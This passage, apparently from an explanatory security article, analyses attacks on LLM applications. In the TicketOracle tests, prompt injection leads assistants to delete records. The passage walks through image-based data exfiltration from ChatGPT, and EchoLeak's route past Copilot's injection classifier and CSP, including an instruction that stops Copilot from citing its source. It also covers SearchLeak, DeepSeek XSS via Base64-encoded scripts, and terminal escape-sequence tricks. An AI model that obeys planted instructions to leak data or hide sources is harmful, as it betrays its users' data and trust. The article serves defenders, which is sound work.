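| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The refusals don't correspond very well to how harmful the requests were. GPT-oss never revealed the user records, but it deleted a record every time. The table may also understate how many requests the assistant carried out, because in every attack except the blind one, a trial counted as a success only if the assistant also reported the result. If it deleted a record without saying so, the trial would have counted as a failure.

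The hardened prompt stopped all the direct attacks on every model. Its list for catching forbidden URLs was text in the prompt, and only the model applied it. It is therefore misleading for Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian to say that the list catches these URLs before the model's reasoning can act on them.

With the ordinary prompt, the planted review worked on Llama in six of ten trials and on GPT-oss in five. With the hardened prompt, it worked on Llama in all ten and on GPT-oss in none. The researchers had also changed the review, adding a false announcement that the permitted list now included the administration service. Llama may have been responding to this new text, so their conclusion that hardening made Llama more vulnerable goes further than the evidence. Even with the same review and independent trials, a gap at least as large as Llama's would appear by chance about 9% of the time.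 The safer conclusion is that a list in the prompt did not protect Llama from text that claimed to update it.

The trials weren't independent either, because all ten took place in one conversation. Claude's refusals to test a port got shorter as the requests repeated, going from long explanations to almost single words, so the earlier exchanges affected the later ones. The researchers made TicketOracle vulnerable on purpose and did not try to refine their attacks against the models that refused. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones they tested.

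### What a refusal is worth

Better models refuse more. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques like those of Pedro and colleagues on the newer models in their test, and the techniques failed. Refusals offer some protection, especially against planted text, because an attacker who hides instructions in a review may have to wait for someone to trigger them and may never see the reply, while someone using the chat directly can keep rephrasing.

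Ten refusals are also weak evidence. An attack that works 26% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing ten times in a row. A later test can also reverse a good result. In the preprint by Pedro and colleagues, the attack that changed a victim's email address did not work on GPT-4, but in the published study it did. The later test may have used better prompts or a different version of GPT-4, and a developer who had relied on the first result would have been exposed either way. In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro and colleagues call a stronger model's resistance "incidental rather than a dependable mitigation".

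Refusals also depend on the model, so an application can lose their protection when its model is replaced. The researchers could switch TicketOracle's model without changing the rest of the site, and a company could do the same to save money. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Llama would have raised the number of successful direct attacks from zero to 40 out of 40, with the same code and prompt.

### Checks in code and on the network

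TicketOracle's assistant could have returned the name of a concert instead of a URL, and the application could have checked that the concert existed and built the address itself, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend. An attacker with complete control of the model could then have fetched the wrong concert but could not have reached the administration service.

Other products need to visit addresses that their developers can't predict. Their code has to convert each URL to a standard form, then reject private addresses and the server's own address. It also has to check every redirect, since a permitted site can send the server on to a forbidden one. A list of permitted domains like APIChain's is simpler, but it leaves every page on those domains open, including a company's administration pages if they share a domain with its public site.

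Network rules still apply when the code misses something. The researchers recommend blocking all outgoing connections except those to trusted destinations. These rules also cover requests that do not come from the URL tool. For example, some programs that read XML, a format for structured data, will fetch an address named in a document, which a model could have written.

But a company firewall would not have protected TicketOracle, because a request from one program to another on the same machine never crosses the network. The server would have needed its own rule to block the assistant from the administration service. A password on that service would also have stopped the attacks, as long as the assistant did not have it.

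## Model output shown to people: Markdown, HTML and terminal codes

TicketOracle's server fetched any URL the model gave it. When a chat page displays a model's answer, the reader's browser similarly fetches the URLs of images in the answer automatically.

### How an image leaks a conversation

Suppose Ana is negotiating with a supplier. She tells a chat assistant that her highest price is 48,000, and later asks it to summarise the supplier's brochure. A hidden line in the brochure tells the model to end its summary with an image, using an address on the supplier's server with Ana's price added to the end.

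The model writes the image in Markdown, as a label followed by the address. The chat page turns this into an image, and Ana's browser requests the picture from that address. The supplier's server logs every address that browsers request, so its log now contains the figure 48,000, whether or not the server returns a picture.

If the model writes a link instead, nothing leaves Ana's computer until she clicks it, unless the program that displays the link fetches it automatically. PromptArmor, a security company, warned in 2026 that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram do this to show a preview. People who talk to an AI agent through one of these apps can lose data without clicking. The agent OpenClaw was exposed to this risk by default when people used it through Telegram.

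### ChatGPT's slow repair

The security researcher Johann Rehberger described the image leak in *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023). Roman Samoilenko had found it in late March 2023, and Rehberger found it independently a few days later. ChatGPT was gaining plugins that could read web pages, so an attacker could put the instructions on a website. Rehberger reported the flaw to OpenAI on 9 April. OpenAI replied that displaying Markdown images was a feature and that it planned no changes.

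Microsoft responded differently to the same flaw in Bing Chat. It restricted images to a short list of its own domains, and Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog, dates the fix to 15 June 2023. (A later post puts it in May.)

OpenAI added its first defence that December. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT web page checked the image's address with an OpenAI service called `url_safe`. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the check still let some data through. Rehberger made one image address for each of the 36 letters and digits, and nine of them passed. That was enough to send the word "hi" as two separate requests. Each app had to call the service itself, and the iPhone app did not, so it had no protection.

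OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025 and explained its approach in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to conversations, so an address ending in Ana's price is unlikely to be in its index. If the crawler has not found the address, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning.

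This is a much better test than whether a domain looks reputable, but it can still allow small leaks. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an attacker whose website has 36 indexed pages could assign one to each letter and digit, then have the model spell out a secret by visiting them. Rehberger suggests preventing repeat visits to the same page, which would make this harder. A six-digit login code is short enough to leak this way, but a long document would take many requests.

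Other developers have been slow to learn from the leaks in ChatGPT. NVIDIA's *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (2025) lists leaks through images and links among the team's three most significant findings from dozens of applications, and says the team still finds them two years after Rehberger's posts.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's emails, files and chats. The EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711) let an outsider take data from Copilot by sending one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs built the attack.

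Before answering a question, Copilot retrieves relevant material, which can include email from outside the company. The researchers could not know what a victim would ask, so they wrote a long email that repeated their instructions under different headings, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence. Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

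Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were for the email's recipient, without mentioning AI.

The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information it had into a web address. Copilot's filter removed external links and images from answers only when the address came straight after the label. It missed the Markdown form that puts the address elsewhere in the text, like a footnote, but the chat page still displayed links and images written that way. Flowise's validator failed for a similar reason, because it interpreted the text differently from the program that ran it.

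The next obstacle was Copilot's CSP, which allowed images from just under 30 domains or groups of domains, so the browser would not contact the attacker's server directly. The researchers looked for a service on the list that could contact the server instead. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, in Microsoft Teams, worked without an invitation.

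The attack could expose any text in the model's context, including the chat history, the emails and files that Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's name. The email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot did not list the email as a source.

Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. It became public on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, as Information Security Buzz notes, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's public record of the flaw doesn't describe what changed.

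Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia reports that Microsoft also confirmed that no customers were affected.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. The victim did not have to click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email. Rehberger also describes the 2023 ChatGPT attack as zero-click. Ravia distinguishes EchoLeak from earlier attacks, in which the user had to direct the chatbot to a malicious page or the attacker could take only very limited data. EchoLeak was easier to use against a stranger, but it differed from earlier attacks only in degree.

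Ravia classifies EchoLeak mainly as indirect prompt injection, and proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text makes a model use trusted data. The term is useful because it points to a defense, which is to keep untrusted text apart from trusted data. NVIDIA's team similarly suggests letting users exclude outside emails or search them separately, but a user could then no longer ask one question about the whole mailbox.

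However, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces Microsoft's record, gives EchoLeak the same kind of weakness label as LangChain's maths tool, one that covers output used by a downstream component. This label is more helpful to a developer. Ravia admits that the email was inherently hard to detect because it could pass for instructions meant for a person. A page that blocked the image would have stopped the automatic leak, however innocent the email looked.

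### When an allowed domain forwards the request

A CSP does not control what servers at allowed domains do with a request. In EchoLeak, the image address pointed to Teams and contained the attacker's address with the stolen data. The browser allowed the request because Teams was on the CSP's list of allowed domains. The Teams server then fetched the attacker's address and delivered the data, which is in effect SSRF started by the victim's browser.

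Attackers can also use redirects to get past a checker that looks only at a link's first address. A browser enforcing a CSP checks the address that the redirect leads to as well. Tenable, a security company that contacted OpenAI in December 2024, found that `url_safe` approved bing.com links that redirected to other people's websites.

Bing, which was also on the list of allowed domains that Ravia published in 2025, provided another way to get data out of Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that starts when the victim clicks a link to Microsoft's real website. The link contains a search request for Copilot to find an email and put its subject line, which may contain a login code, in the address of an image. Copilot runs the request as soon as the page opens.

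Copilot wrapped each completed answer in a code block, as a defence, so that the browser would show any HTML as text. But Copilot displays answers as it writes them, so the browser rendered the HTML and requested the image it referenced before the code block appeared. The request went to Bing's image search, and Bing's server fetched the attacker's URL.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records no exploitation of SearchLeak and says Microsoft has fully mitigated it. Microsoft rates its severity as critical but gives it a CVSS score of 6.5. The US National Vulnerability Database scored EchoLeak 7.5, and the two assessments differ only in that SearchLeak needs a click. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 because it judged that the effects reached beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data. Varonis's *CoSnitch* (August 2026) describes another one-click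 leak, in Copilot Personal.

Varonis recommends checking an allow-list for any domain that fetches URLs supplied by users. This check takes a lot of work for a list like Copilot's, where a single entry can cover every SharePoint site, including an attacker's. A safer list would be limited to servers that only store images.

### Scripts in the chat page

An image leaks only what the model puts in its URL, but a script that runs in a chat page can often do anything the user can do there.

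Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* describes such a flaw, which Rehberger found in DeepSeek's chat site in 2024. Rehberger asked the model for a list of strings that testers use to look for XSS, and the page ran one of them. To turn this into an attack on someone else, Rehberger hid a script in a text file that a victim might upload for analysis.

The script was encoded in Base64, which makes data look like a random string of letters and digits. Instructions in the file told the model to decode the string and return only the result, without formatting it as code. The chat page inserted the result as HTML, and the browser ran the script. The script could read the user's session token, which proves to the site that the user is logged in. Anyone who obtained the token could take over the account. Rehberger's script only displayed the token on the screen, but it could easily have sent the token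 to another server.

DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after Rehberger reported it through the app's contact form.

Rehberger encoded the script because filters and models often reject obvious ones. A filter that looks for scripts in uploaded files would have missed this one, because it first appeared in readable form in the model's output. HTML-encoding that output when adding it to the page would have stopped the script from running, whatever the file contained.

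Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify the DeepSeek case as *reflected* XSS, because the script came back in the immediate response. In *stored* XSS, the application saves the script and displays it later. For example, a model might summarise a customer's complaint as a support ticket, and a script in the summary would run in the browser of every employee who opened the ticket. Stored XSS is usually more dangerous, because one message can affect many people, none of whom has to upload anything.

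A script in a model's output can also cause code to run outside the browser. *New, old and new-old web vulnerabilities in the Era of LLMs* (Nastaj, 2024) describes a flaw in LoLLMs, an open-source chat application that can run code. A victim uploaded a document containing a script and asked about the document, and the model repeated the script in its answer. The script ran in the victim's browser and sent Python code to LoLLMs, which executed it and gave the attacker control of a command line on the victim's machine.

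Unsafe display was rare in Ma and colleagues' LiLCVE dataset, but the dataset covers open-source components and so leaves out services such as Copilot.

### Terminal escape sequences

Many programmers use AI assistants in a terminal. A terminal carries out *escape sequences*, which consist of an invisible control character followed by a short code. Programs normally use them to colour text or move the cursor. If a command-line assistant prints a model's output unchanged, the terminal will also carry out any escape sequences in it.

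*Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, builds on Leon Derczynski's discovery that many models can produce terminal control characters. Rehberger wrote a small program that sent a file to OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the reply in the terminal. Instructions in a malicious file or web page could make the reply change the terminal's colours, clear the screen or hide text.

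The more serious effects depended on the terminal. Some terminals let the output write to the clipboard. Most of those Rehberger tried removed the final line break from the copied text, but at least one did not, so pasting the text could run a command immediately. The terminal in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, displayed links containing data from the prompt, but asked for confirmation before opening them. Apple's Terminal had no clickable links, but an escape sequence could make it look up a domain name. An attacker who controls the domain can see the lookup, so data placed in the name leaks without a click. David Leadbeater had publicised this flaw the year before, and it still worked.

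Rehberger tested a demonstration program, so these results do not show that any particular assistant was vulnerable. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a vulnerable assistant, version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line programming tool. The company tested it with a malicious tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other software. Claude Code did not filter escape sequences from the malicious tool's description or output.

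In one test, the tool returned a description of the user's computers with one sentence in white text. The user could not see the sentence on a white background, but the model read it and recommended downloading software from the attacker's server. This trick would fail on a dark background, but Trail of Bits describes others that do not depend on colour. For instance, a tool could move the cursor back and print a reassuring security report over its malicious instructions.

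Trail of Bits did not report a response from Anthropic. In July 2025, Trail of Bits released a wrapper for MCP tools with an option to remove the control characters (*We built the security layer MCP always needed*, 2025).

*ANSI Escape Sequence Injection in OpenClaw ACP Prompts* (CVE Reports, 2026) describes a related flaw in OpenClaw, whose command-line program did not remove escape sequences from information about tools. An attacker could therefore disguise a permission request and trick the user into approving a malicious command. This matters because developers often rely on human approval to catch what other defences miss.

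The text in the Claude Code and OpenClaw cases came from tools, not a model, so strictly speaking they fall outside insecure output handling. But the text still ends up in a terminal, and the fix is the same. Trail of Bits suggests replacing the escape character with a harmless placeholder, since every sequence that modern terminals recognise starts with it. This misses one of Rehberger's tests, which used the backspace character to delete text. Rehberger prefers to print control characters as visible symbols, as the Unix command `cat -v` does, which handles both escape sequences and backspaces.

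### What the defences cost users

| Output | Defence | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text on a web page | Encode all HTML | No formatting from HTML in the answer |
| Formatted text on a web page | Sanitize the HTML, keeping only harmless elements | No interactive content |
| Images | Allow only listed sources | No pictures from other sites |
| Links | Show the full address before opening it | An extra step for each link |
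| Terminal text | Remove control characters or make them visible | No colours or links from the model |

These defences do not replace one another. HTML encoding does not stop a Markdown image if the page converts the Markdown afterwards. The kind of CSP that OWASP recommends against XSS can block scripts and still allow images from anywhere, so developers have to set rules for both scripts and images. SearchLeak shows that each piece of an answer must be sanitized before the browser receives it. The assistant may then have to hold back unfinished HTML, but the delay should be barely noticeable.

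Some companies have chosen simpler, more restrictive fixes. Amazon stopped its Q assistant from producing any links, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in January 2024. Microsoft disabled images in its Azure AI Playground by inserting a space into the Markdown, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*. Removing links is safer than asking users to judge them, but makes an assistant's sources harder to check.

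Showing the full address protects only users who can recognise a bad one. In NVIDIA's example, the stolen text is encoded and looks like the random characters found in many ordinary links. OpenAI argues that frequent warnings don't help much, because people learn to click through them. Its warning appears only when the crawler has not seen the address, so users can open known public pages without interruption.
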